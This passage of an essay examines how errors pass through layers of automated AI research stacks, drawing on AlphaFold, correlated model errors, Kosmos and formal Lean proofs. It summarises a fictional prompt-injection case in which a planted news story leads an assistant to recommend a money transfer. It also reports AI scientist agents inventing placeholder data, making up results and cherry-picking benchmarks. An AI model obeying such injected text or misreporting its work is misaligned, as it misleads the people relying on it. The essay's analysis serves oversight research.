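Gu and colleagues say that people almost never specify or verify abstraction layers formally, and often describe the interfaces only in ordinary language. The computer industry has prospered anyway. Most programmers can reasonably ignore machine code because their language is clearly defined and its many users over the years would have noticed if compilers often went wrong. People could in principle come to trust a research stack in the same way, but an agent that its developers replace every few months has little time to build up such a record.

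### Leaks

In a 2002 essay, the programmer Joel Spolsky proposed a "law of leaky abstractions": every non-trivial abstraction fails to hide some detail of the layer below. In one of his examples, a program gets the same result whether it goes through a large grid of numbers row by row or column by column, but one order may be much slower because of how the computer arranges memory. A programmer who wants to know why has to learn about the layer she was supposed to ignore. Spolsky concluded that abstractions save people time working but not time learning.

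In scientific software, a leak may also change the answer. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes ready-made Python functions that compute integrals. They accept several kinds of data and may not treat them as the programmer expects. When that happens, the function still returns a number, and the programmer may not find the error by tracing her own code, because that code is correct.

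Experts can miss such errors too. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a large cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. They found coding errors and differences in integration accuracy. According to Creel, cosmologists had not known about the integration errors until then.

Hardware can also affect the layers above it. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and neither the algorithm nor the code would reveal the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a simulation may give different results if scientists change the programming language, the compiler or the machine. A layer that makes different computers interchangeable, like the lowest one in the Oak Ridge design, therefore needs a specification of how much the results may vary.

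A proof about a program's source code would not rule out faults added by the compiler. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a secret entrance whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. It also recognises its own source code and adds both tricks to every new copy of itself. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, so anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, even though each compiler still passes the fault to the next.

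Thompson argued that reading a program's source code cannot establish trust in the program, because other programs turn that source into what runs. David Wheeler later worked out a defence that rebuilds the compiler with a second, independent one and compares the results, much as the cosmologists did with their two packages. The gap between source code and what runs is wider for language models. Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one the system learns. Even if a developer published all the training code, readers would still not know what the trained model does.

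### AlphaFold as a layer

AlphaFold is a good test of how far an AI model can meet this standard, because its interface is unusually informative. It gives the user two kinds of confidence estimate along with the predicted structure. One is a score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid, where a score above 90 indicates very high confidence in the structure there. The other estimates the error in the position of one part of the protein relative to another. A careful user can therefore see when AlphaFold has predicted two halves of a protein well but the angle between them is highly uncertain.

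These estimates are useful because higher confidence goes with smaller errors on average, but they don't guarantee that the prediction for a particular protein is accurate. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold predictions directly with experimental X-ray data. Many matched remarkably well, but some very high-confidence predictions were wrong, either in local detail or in how large parts of the protein were oriented.

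Some proteins have two stable shapes and switch between them. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 such proteins in 2022 and found that 94% of its predictions matched one known shape and missed the other. Its confidence was moderate to high for about three-quarters of the amino acids in the switching regions. The proteins do take the predicted shapes, so the predictions were not exactly wrong, but a user who did not know about the second shape would not have learned of it from the confidence score.

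Google DeepMind warns users that it has not validated AlphaFold for predicting the effects of mutations, and that the program may return a folded structure for a protein that a mutation would cause to unfold. AlphaFold 2 also left out drugs and other molecules that attach to a protein and change its shape, but AlphaFold 3 can include many of them.

AlphaFold's specification is therefore statistical, and it covers a narrower question than many users have. The score estimates how close the prediction is to a structure that an experiment would find, but not whether a drug will bind to the protein. A biologist can ignore the model's internal workings, but she needs to know this difference, just as the user of a statistics package needs to know that the patients should be independent of one another.

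### The form of an answer and its truth

The layer above has to call many such tools, and builders of agent systems have begun to standardise how this happens. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaster*, present a framework for scientific agents in which every tool has a defined type of input, output and error. The system checks an agent's request before passing it to the tool, then reports success or failure in a standard form. For a tool Tᵢ with inputs Iᵢ, outputs Yᵢ and errors Eᵢ, they write

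Dispatch(Tᵢ, ·) : Iᵢ → Ok(Yᵢ) ⊔ Err(Eᵢ).

So every input of the right type produces either an output of the right type or an error of a known type. A failed call becomes one more observation for the agent to act on.

This guarantee is much weaker than CompCert's. Both CompCert and EvoMaster's dispatcher either report an error or return an output, but CompCert's output is a correct translation, while the dispatcher's is only guaranteed to have the correct form. Suppose an agent requests a calculation of how strongly a drug binds to a protein but submits the structure of the wrong protein. The request has the right type, the tool runs normally, and the answer comes back marked "Ok". Types catch many ordinary mistakes, such as a missing argument, but they are shallow specifications in Gu and colleagues' sense.

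Zhu and colleagues also ran something close to a replacement test. They kept EvoMaster's tools, prompts and workflow the same and changed only the language model. Across ten benchmarks, the average score was 58.0% with GPT-5.4, 63.7% with GLM-5.2 and 55.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nobody had to redesign the workflow for the new models, so they were interchangeable in form. They were not interchangeable in what they delivered: GLM-5.2 did better than GPT-5.4 on nine of the ten benchmarks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on five. (Some of the difference may come from the settings, because GPT-5.4 ran at medium reasoning effort and the other two at maximum.)

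Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that specification is the undeveloped part of AI oversight. They divide oversight into making an agent's behaviour visible, specifying what it may do, controlling what it can affect, evaluating it, and referring problems to people. The other four depend on the specification. For example, engineers cannot set up a monitor until somebody has decided what it should flag.

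Their main illustration is a fictional case based on documented attacks. A financial firm has an AI assistant that reads the news and drafts emails to clients. An attacker publishes a news story containing a hidden instruction to recommend a money transfer, the assistant puts the recommendation in a draft, and a busy manager sends it. The firm had complete logs, and the assistant could only draft emails. But nobody had written, in a form the system could check, a rule that news may inform a summary but may not lead to recommendations for action.

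Kumar and Jha look for four signs of a mature engineering discipline: a shared vocabulary, design principles, standards for combining specifications, and practices for managing changes to them. Software engineering, database design and cryptography have all four, but specifications for AI agents had none in the systems Kumar and Jha surveyed. Their diagnosis is plausible but not established, because the survey was informal and they have no measured results yet from the prototype they are building.

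Kumar and Jha's examples also suggest that some specifications will be much easier to write than others. In one, an agent maintains a database in which each customer must have exactly one current record, and the system rejects any change that breaks this rule, whatever the agent was trying to do. In another, an agent that suggests drug doses must cite at least one source from an approved collection. A program can easily check that the citation exists, but checking that the source supports the dose is much harder. Kumar and Jha chose databases for their prototype because engineers had spent decades working out the rules. Scientists have comparable rules for units and file formats, but hardly any that define a thorough literature search.

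### When the parts adapt to one another

A system can have well-defined parts and still lose the benefits of modularity. A climate model combines modules for the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land. These modules contain sub-models of processes such as cloud formation. Many of these processes are too small for the model's grid, so modellers replace them with simpler descriptions and adjust the parameters, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with physics.

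Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argued that this makes "analytic understanding" of climate models, the ability to tell how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures, extremely difficult or even impossible. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons. The modules affect one another throughout a run, so nobody can work out the overall result by studying each module separately. Modellers also develop new sub-models to work with existing ones. Lenhard and Winsberg call this interdependence "fuzzy modularity". When the whole model performs badly, modellers may add a kludge, a local fix with no theoretical basis that happens to work for this combination of sub-models, and later parts may come to depend on it. Lenhard and Winsberg argue that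 the result is a form of "confirmation holism", in which scientists cannot assess the merits of each sub-model independently.

*Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022) extends the argument to complex simulations in general, where some tuning and kludging is unavoidable. The second premise above fails for these simulations. A sub-model that modellers have tuned to its neighbours depends on their actual behaviour, including their errors, and may stop working if someone replaces a neighbour with a more accurate one.

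Research stacks could go the same way. Kumar and Jha observe that the specifications of deployed agents are typically system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, which individual engineers change as they see fit. If a data agent tends to overstate its findings, an engineer might add a kludge by telling the AI scientist to discount them. If someone later installs a more careful data agent, the AI scientist will discount findings that were already cautious.

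O'Loughlin thinks Lenhard and Winsberg go too far, since they admit that scientists have traced some errors. In his example, a model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research produced surface temperatures that were too high when scientists gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that its cloud-producing components were the main cause. A defender of Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that those components failed only in combination with the rest of the model, but O'Loughlin points out that the same reply could be made to any diagnosis, which would leave no reason to study how climate scientists actually find errors. He attributes more of the difficulty to comparisons between many models, where knowledge of each one is spread across many experts.

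This seems right about errors that people know they have. The scientists could see that the temperatures were too high, could rerun the model as often as they liked, and knew it well enough to decide what to vary. *Fixing high ECS models* (2022) raises the same issue for recent climate models that are too sensitive to greenhouse gases, and discusses whether scientists can repair them piece by piece. In a research stack, agents could easily do 300 reruns if the demanding steps were computational, but repeating a laboratory experiment that many times would be much harder. Somebody would also have to notice that the answer was wrong.

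Creel accepts that kludges make systems opaque and that some of the opacity will remain. But she rejects the conclusion that scientists should give up on transparency and judge a system by its results alone. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data. People can have any one of these without the others, so losing one is no reason to stop pursuing the rest.

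The balloon telescope, for example, needs run transparency because a run could go wrong even if the algorithm and code were perfect. A group of Google researchers also needed run transparency when they wanted to know what an image-recognition network had learned to look for in a dumbbell. They generated pictures that the network would classify as dumbbells, and the pictures included human arms, probably because the network had seen few dumbbells without someone lifting them. The researchers found this problem with the training data without working out what each artificial neuron did.

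Creel also argues that tracing a model's success or failure to one of its parts, as Lenhard and Winsberg want, would not always bring understanding. A political scientist may find that the state of the economy accounts for most of a model's success in predicting elections and still not know why the economy matters so much.

Her reply deals only with the opacity that troubles skilled and knowledgeable users, and sets aside cases where people have the information but cannot understand it. This limit matters for research stacks. An auditable history of an agent's work, such as Anthropic offers, gives a bioinformatician run transparency, but the person at the top may get only a long file they cannot understand.

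### Which layers have usable specifications

Specifications in research stacks become vaguer towards the top, whereas Dijkstra's levels became easier to work with. Numerical routines, databases and calibrated instruments have written specifications, and scientists can usually ignore how they work if they respect the stated conditions. Most of these specifications are informal, and the errors in the cosmology packages show why it is useful to compare even standard tools with one another when a result matters.

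A predictive model has a usable specification if its developers have measured its errors on cases like the user's. With AlphaFold, higher layers need to receive the confidence scores along with the predicted structure. An agent that reports only a "plausible pocket" leaves out the scores that made the model safe to use.

Most agents' specifications cover only the form of their answers. For some tasks, such as formal proofs, a reliable program can also check the content. The user can then ignore how the agent found the answer, although she still needs to know that the formal statement captures her question. No program can reliably check whether a two-page summary has left out the most important study.

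The AI scientist has no usable specification, and it is hard to see what one would look like. Two good AI scientists given the same question might propose different hypotheses, as two good human scientists would, and nobody would want to prevent this by requiring them to be interchangeable. Rules can still limit an AI scientist's budget or require it to report failed experiments. But the person who receives its findings cannot use a specification to confirm that they are sound, so she has to judge them by the evidence from the lower layers.

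## How errors travel from one layer to the next

Evidence passes through many steps before it reaches the person at the top of a research stack, and even a small error rate at each step adds up quickly.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose a result takes n steps and is correct only if every step is correct. If each step is correct with probability p and errors at different steps are independent, the result is correct with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will complete 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

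Checking makes a chain of steps much more reliable. If a checker catches and repairs 80% of the errors at each step, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and a 20-step chain succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

Now add a second checker that also misses 20% of errors. If the two checkers' misses are independent, an error gets past both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Only 0.2% of steps then stay wrong, and the chain succeeds about 96% of the time. But the checkers may tend to miss the same errors. Let q be the share of errors that each one misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Both checkers miss an error with probability

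q² + ρq(1 − q).

For q = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%, and the chain succeeds about 89% of the time. The correlation removes about half of the second checker's benefit. At ρ = 1, the formula reduces to q, and the second checker adds no benefit.

Real stacks may break the assumptions behind these figures. Checkers sometimes reject correct work. The 80% catch rate also has to hold for the errors this agent makes, which is doubtful if the agent and the checker are the same model. Errors at different steps may not be independent either, which can make the chain succeed more often than the figures suggest. If an agent misunderstood the question in 5% of runs and got every step wrong in those runs, but otherwise made no mistakes, the chain would succeed 95% of the time. The failures would be harder to spot, though, because the steps would be consistent with one another.

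### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Jeannot argues that closed-loop AI research has this problem. In human science, on this account, the people who produce results and the people who check them differ in equipment, training and incentives, so their errors are largely uncorrelated and disagreements expose mistakes. In a closed AI pipeline, agents built on the same models propose the hypothesis, design the experiment, analyse the data and validate the result. Jeannot calls an AI replication only "an echo" because the agents that check the work share the biases of the agents that proposed the hypothesis.

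The essay offers no measurements to support this. Builders also have an obvious remedy, which is to use models from different companies at different stages, as the Earth-science design does for its reviewing agents. How well this works depends largely on whether different models make different mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes, so a model that checks another's work can miss its errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked the others' answers, it overrated the models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right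 whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of votes:

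k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

More judges would not help much, because the formula's result never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

Figures for newer models are similar. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average correlations of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set, across 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the mixed set, the correlation was 0.53 for pairs from the same company and 0.46 for pairs from different companies, so changing supplier helps only a little. Chen also found that all 67 models in a larger pool failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the share predicted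 from the correlations between pairs. No vote among those models could have produced the right answer to these problems.

The two-checker formula depends on a slightly different quantity, how often two models miss the same *false claim*. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured this with three small models and found correlations of 0.37 to 0.40 for claims with an altered name or number, and about 0.32 for scientific claims. Correlations from 0.3 to 0.46 would put the 20-step chain's success rate between 89% and 92%, so 0.5 was slightly pessimistic. The same models also wrongly rejected about 40% of the true versions of the altered claims, an error that the simple arithmetic leaves out.

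Models' errors may be more strongly correlated on tasks that call for an estimate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 for rough numerical estimates by small models. At that level, 30 answers are about as informative as 1.65 independent ones.

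Some of this correlation comes from hard questions and faulty tests rather than shared training. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and found that the test was at fault in six. Kohli tried to control for difficulty, measured by disagreement among human annotators, and found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. The cause hardly matters to someone relying on two checkers, because the error gets through either way.

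Humans also share blind spots, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth only four to six independent votes. Jeannot is right that AI checkers are less independent than human ones, but the difference is smaller than the essay suggests. A second AI checker is still worth having, but agreement among many of them is much weaker evidence than it looks. A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

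### Errors that come back

Jeannot's second claim is that a flawed result can enter the data used to train the next generation of models, which then treat it as background knowledge. This has already happened with a nonsense phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy". A fraud investigator suggested to Retraction Watch (2025) that it may have begun with a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" stood directly opposite "electron microscopy" and faulty scanning could have joined them. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri found the phrase in the output of GPT-3 but not of older models, and traced it to Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Claude 3.5 produced it too. The researchers' own article, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025), calls such an error a "digital fossil" and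 describes it as nearly impossible to remove.

Errors can also return without any retraining. In early 2024 a Swedish team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two fake preprints about it, at least one of which said the whole paper was made up. By April several chatbots were describing the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. That was probably too soon for the preprints to have entered training data, so the chatbots most likely found them through web search. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers then cited the preprints in a peer-reviewed paper, which the journal later retracted. A literature agent could pick up a false finding just as quickly.

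Neither error came from an AI scientist, so these cases show that errors can spread this way, but not how much bad automated research has done so. Jeannot's worry differs from "model collapse", in which models repeatedly trained on their own output lose the rare cases in the original data. *Context Collapse* (2026) surveys research on model collapse and notes an objection that many catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training set-ups. Even if collapse never happens, a single plausible false result could mislead later systems.

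The literature is already biased, because journals prefer positive results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) measures this bias as the share of hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology this is roughly 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The paper then assumes that an AI scientist multiplies the bias by 1.4 when it retrieves papers, by 1.3 when it summarises them and by 1.2 when an automated reviewer scores the result, or by about 2.2 in all. These multipliers are loosely based on studies of related biases, and nobody has measured them in a working AI scientist, but the mechanism is believable. An agent that reads only the early papers on "ego depletion", the theory that using self-control wears it out, would find consistent support and miss the large replication that found little evidence for it.

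### Kosmos, layer by layer

Kosmos, the system that FutureHouse credits with doing six months of research in a day, offers a rare chance to compare accuracy at different layers. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Kosmos*. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, Kosmos gives up to ten tasks to data-analysis and literature agents, then adds summaries of their results to a shared world model, which it uses to choose the next tasks. A run can last 12 hours and involves about 200 agent sessions, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

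Kosmos's developers took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked experts to check them with their own analyses and literature searches, without seeing its code or citations. The experts judged 79.4% of the statements accurate.

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Number of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

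(Mitchener and colleagues report only the percentages, but these are the only counts that fit them.)

Accuracy seems to fall towards the interpretive layer, but the evidence is thin. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The chain arithmetic would predict some of this fall, because a statement that combines one analysis with one claim from the literature needs both to be right, and 0.855 × 0.821 ≈ 0.70. To bring that down to the observed 58%, the combining itself would have to go wrong about one time in six. This is only a rough reconstruction, since the published figures do not show where each error began. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. If they are right, many of these errors arise in the interpretive layer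 itself, and better tools in the layers below would not fix them.

Links from claims to evidence also help less at the top layer. A reader can trace a claim about gene activity to its code and rerun the code, but an inference that combines an analysis with a paper appears in neither. An average report also contains 75 to 100 claims, which is a lot to trace. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

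An outside audit found another problem that a link to the code would not reveal. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology against random sets of genes. The first was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. The data covered only four cell lines, the correlation was weak and in the opposite direction to the prediction, and 76% of random gene sets produced one at least as strong. The second hypothesis named two genes. One did no better than chance, but the other, CDO1, predicted part of the radiation response better than 99.6% of random genes. The result for the third, a 12-gene signature for the return of prostate cancer, was ambiguous. The code for the p53 claim would have shown a reader how Kosmos calculated the score, but the reader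 would have had to think of the random-gene test to learn that the score did no better than chance.

### Failures on record

Evaluations of other AI scientists have found errors that a reader of the finished paper could easily miss. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) summarises a study by Luo and colleagues (2025) of two open-source systems. The systems picked favourable benchmarks, let test data overlap with training data, misused metrics and selected results after seeing them. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect these faults.

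An agent whose code fails to run may generate placeholder data and report results as if the analysis had worked, according to *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026). This is a particularly bad way for an error to travel because the next layer receives an obvious breakdown as an ordinary result. A tool interface that reports every error in a standard form cannot prevent this if the agent receiving the error does not pass it on.

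The upper layers also add their own mistakes. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes agents in a physics simulation that defended general claims their own data contradicted. It also cites an evaluation of the first version of AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers. In that evaluation, 42% of experiments failed, and the system's own review scores did not reveal that results had been made up.

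Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, looked for patterns in 103 papers by an autonomous system called FARS, using scores and criticisms from an automated reviewer. The reviewer criticized low-scoring papers more often for weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and poor statistical validation. But it could miss the same problems that FARS does.

Most of these evaluations list kinds of failure without reporting how often they occur in today's stronger systems. Human scientists make many of the same mistakes. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a survey of 294 papers across 17 fields in which complex machine-learning models appeared to beat simpler ones. That advantage collapsed once the surveyors corrected for leaks between training and test data.

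### What interrupts the chain

Defenders of automated science can reply that pⁿ describes an unbroken chain, but that experiments usually interrupt the chain in research. Suppose that 36 of every 100 chains end in a true hypothesis, and that an experiment confirms 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. About 29 true hypotheses and 3 false ones will be confirmed, so about 90% of the confirmed findings are true even though most of the chains failed. The failures waste time and money, but most are never published as findings.

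This works only if the chains produce a reasonable share of true hypotheses. If 5 in 100 were true, the same experiment would confirm 4 true ones and about 5 false ones. The experiment also has to test the claim that matters. In the kidney example, switching off gene B in cultured cells shows that the gene affects scar protein in a dish, but not that a drug against it would help patients. And if an agent with the same blind spots designs the experiment and interprets the readings, the experiment only partly interrupts the errors. Jeannot accepts that contact with nature is the ultimate check, but asks who will read the raw output when machines run the laboratory.

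Evidence can also expose an error if it is truly independent of the original result. Kosmos proposed that certain neurons become vulnerable with age because they lose enzymes that keep an "eat me" signal off their surface. Mitchener and colleagues had their data-analysis agent retest the claim several times, which guards against a chance error but not against a bias in the agent. They also found the pattern in another research group's data, though the effect was smaller. This second check is far more convincing, because a mistake in Kosmos's dataset could not have carried over to the other group's data.

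Outside evidence can compensate for similarity among checkers. Zhou and Lin's three models unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false scientific claims when given only the claim, and none when also given the relevant abstract, though their errors were still slightly correlated. When a crude search engine replaced the trusted references, the panel still accepted few false claims, but the share of true claims it accepted fell from 60% to about 30%. A new discovery may have no trusted reference, so outside evidence is more useful for checking the literature layer than for checking the AI scientist's own hypotheses.

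Finally, many errors do not affect the conclusion. If only one in five does, an error rate of 5% per step has the same effect as one of 1%, and the 20-step chain succeeds 82% of the time without any checker. In one test, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, using data that a human team had already studied. Only nine of its top fifteen chemicals matched the team's list, but it reached the same conclusion about how the cooled brain saves energy, because that conclusion rested on a broad pattern. When a conclusion depends on a single step, an error in that step can change it. If the kidney stack's data agent misplaces the gene ranked 35th of 40, the recommendation stays the same, but if it discards the wrong cells, gene B may never have belonged on the list, and the doctor would still see 40 genes.

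## Checking a result that nobody understands

The doctor in the kidney example cannot retrace the agents' work, but she would not have to if someone could test their answer directly. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A person looking for two numbers that multiply to 8,051 might try dividing it by the primes in order and succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. Anyone can then confirm that 83 × 97 is correct with one multiplication, without knowing how the answer was found or trusting whoever found it.

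The factors of a number are a certificate, meaning evidence that lets people verify a claim without repeating the search. Many research claims have no certificate, so people can check them only by searching again. One example is a literature agent's claim to have found every relevant study.

How safely people can use a result they do not understand depends on the best check available:

| Best check available | Typical claim | What may still be wrong after a pass |
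|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A theorem holds | The formal statement may not say what its author meant |
| Running code | A new program sorts lists faster | It may fail on inputs nobody tried |
| Physical test | A protein binds to a target | It may behave differently in the body |
| Long trial | A drug slows kidney scarring | Other patients may respond differently, or harm may appear later |
| Expert judgment only | An argument explains why a disease begins | The experts may share a mistake |

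Checks near the top are mostly quicker and depend less on opinion. A long trial may be the only check that measures what patients care about, but it takes years, while agents can produce another hypothesis within hours.

A claim can also move up the table. Proofs in ordinary prose belong at the bottom. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. If someone rewrites a prose proof in a formal language, a computer can check it instead.

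### What the kernel checks

Lean, the formal language that many of these projects use, separates finding a proof from checking it. Suppose we want to prove that the square of an odd number is odd. We first define "odd": n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The proof then has to supply a whole number that does the same job for n². Since

(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1,

the number 2k² + 2k will do. A small program called the kernel checks that this number has the required form and that each rewriting follows from a fixed rule or from a theorem it has already checked. An AI system may have tried a thousand useless numbers first, but none of that reaches the kernel. CompCert checks some of its optimisations in the same way.

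Readers can therefore ignore how the proof came about. They need to trust the kernel and be sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. They should also check the axioms, the assumptions that the proof relies on.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Trail of Bits, a security company, exploited a flaw in a function that extracts a piece of a string of text. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. The company could therefore "prove" that one string was both empty and not empty, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from a contradiction.

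The bogus proof relied on an optional shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the result as an extra axiom, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms shows the extra one beside the three standard ones. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days of the report.

Kernels can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent one in Lean that affected soundness, the guarantee that only true statements pass. The usual defence is to run the proof through a second checker that other people wrote. Because a kernel is small, writing a second one is much more manageable than writing a second AI scientist.

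### A statement that means something else

The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement is the one its author had in mind. Xena gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Yet the statement looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

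This slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failed attempts would eventually lead someone to the mistake. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an agent formalises it and leaves out the word "prime". Every even number n is the sum of 0 and n, so Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might believe that the conjecture had been proved.

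A mathematician who knows Lean would catch either slip at a glance, but many statements are far longer. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has definitions that human experts have checked carefully, but it does not yet cover all of mathematics. Xena reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof.

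A formal proof also does not vouch for the prose proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument for a true claim, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), as anyone can confirm by setting x = 0. Asked to turn this argument into Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the right factors. Someone told that the proof "compiles in Lean" would correctly believe the theorem and wrongly believe the argument on the page.

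Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five because it derives its bound differently. They say that the Lean code fails to show that the paper's argument is right, but not that the argument is wrong. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it gives little indication of how often a careful translation of one paper will go wrong.

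The mismatch matters for intelligibility because the prose is the part that people read. A mathematician could learn a false lemma from a paper whose main theorem a computer has confirmed.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed a year to repair it. In August 2026, agents built on Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, according to Anthropic.

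Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a formal proof for which people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The AI agents posted intermediate statements to a shared platform, usually checked that one another's statements were true as written, and then proved them. These checks caught several false statements before anyone spent time trying to prove them.

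The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had a 99.99% chance of being correct, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them were correct would be only about 5%. The kernel keeps errors from accumulating, however long the chain becomes, by rejecting a faulty step when it occurs.

Anthropic also dealt with the other weak points. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, two external checkers passed it, and a comparison program confirmed that the goal matches Mathlib's statement of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, reviewed the code. His computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone may repeat the check if they have powerful enough hardware, which not everyone does.

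People already understood this result. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, which number theorists had explained and taught. The machine proof made the theorem more certain, and people who want to know why it is true can still read the human one.

### The classification and its errors

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups. Mathematicians proved that every finite simple group belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat the proof as a chance to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

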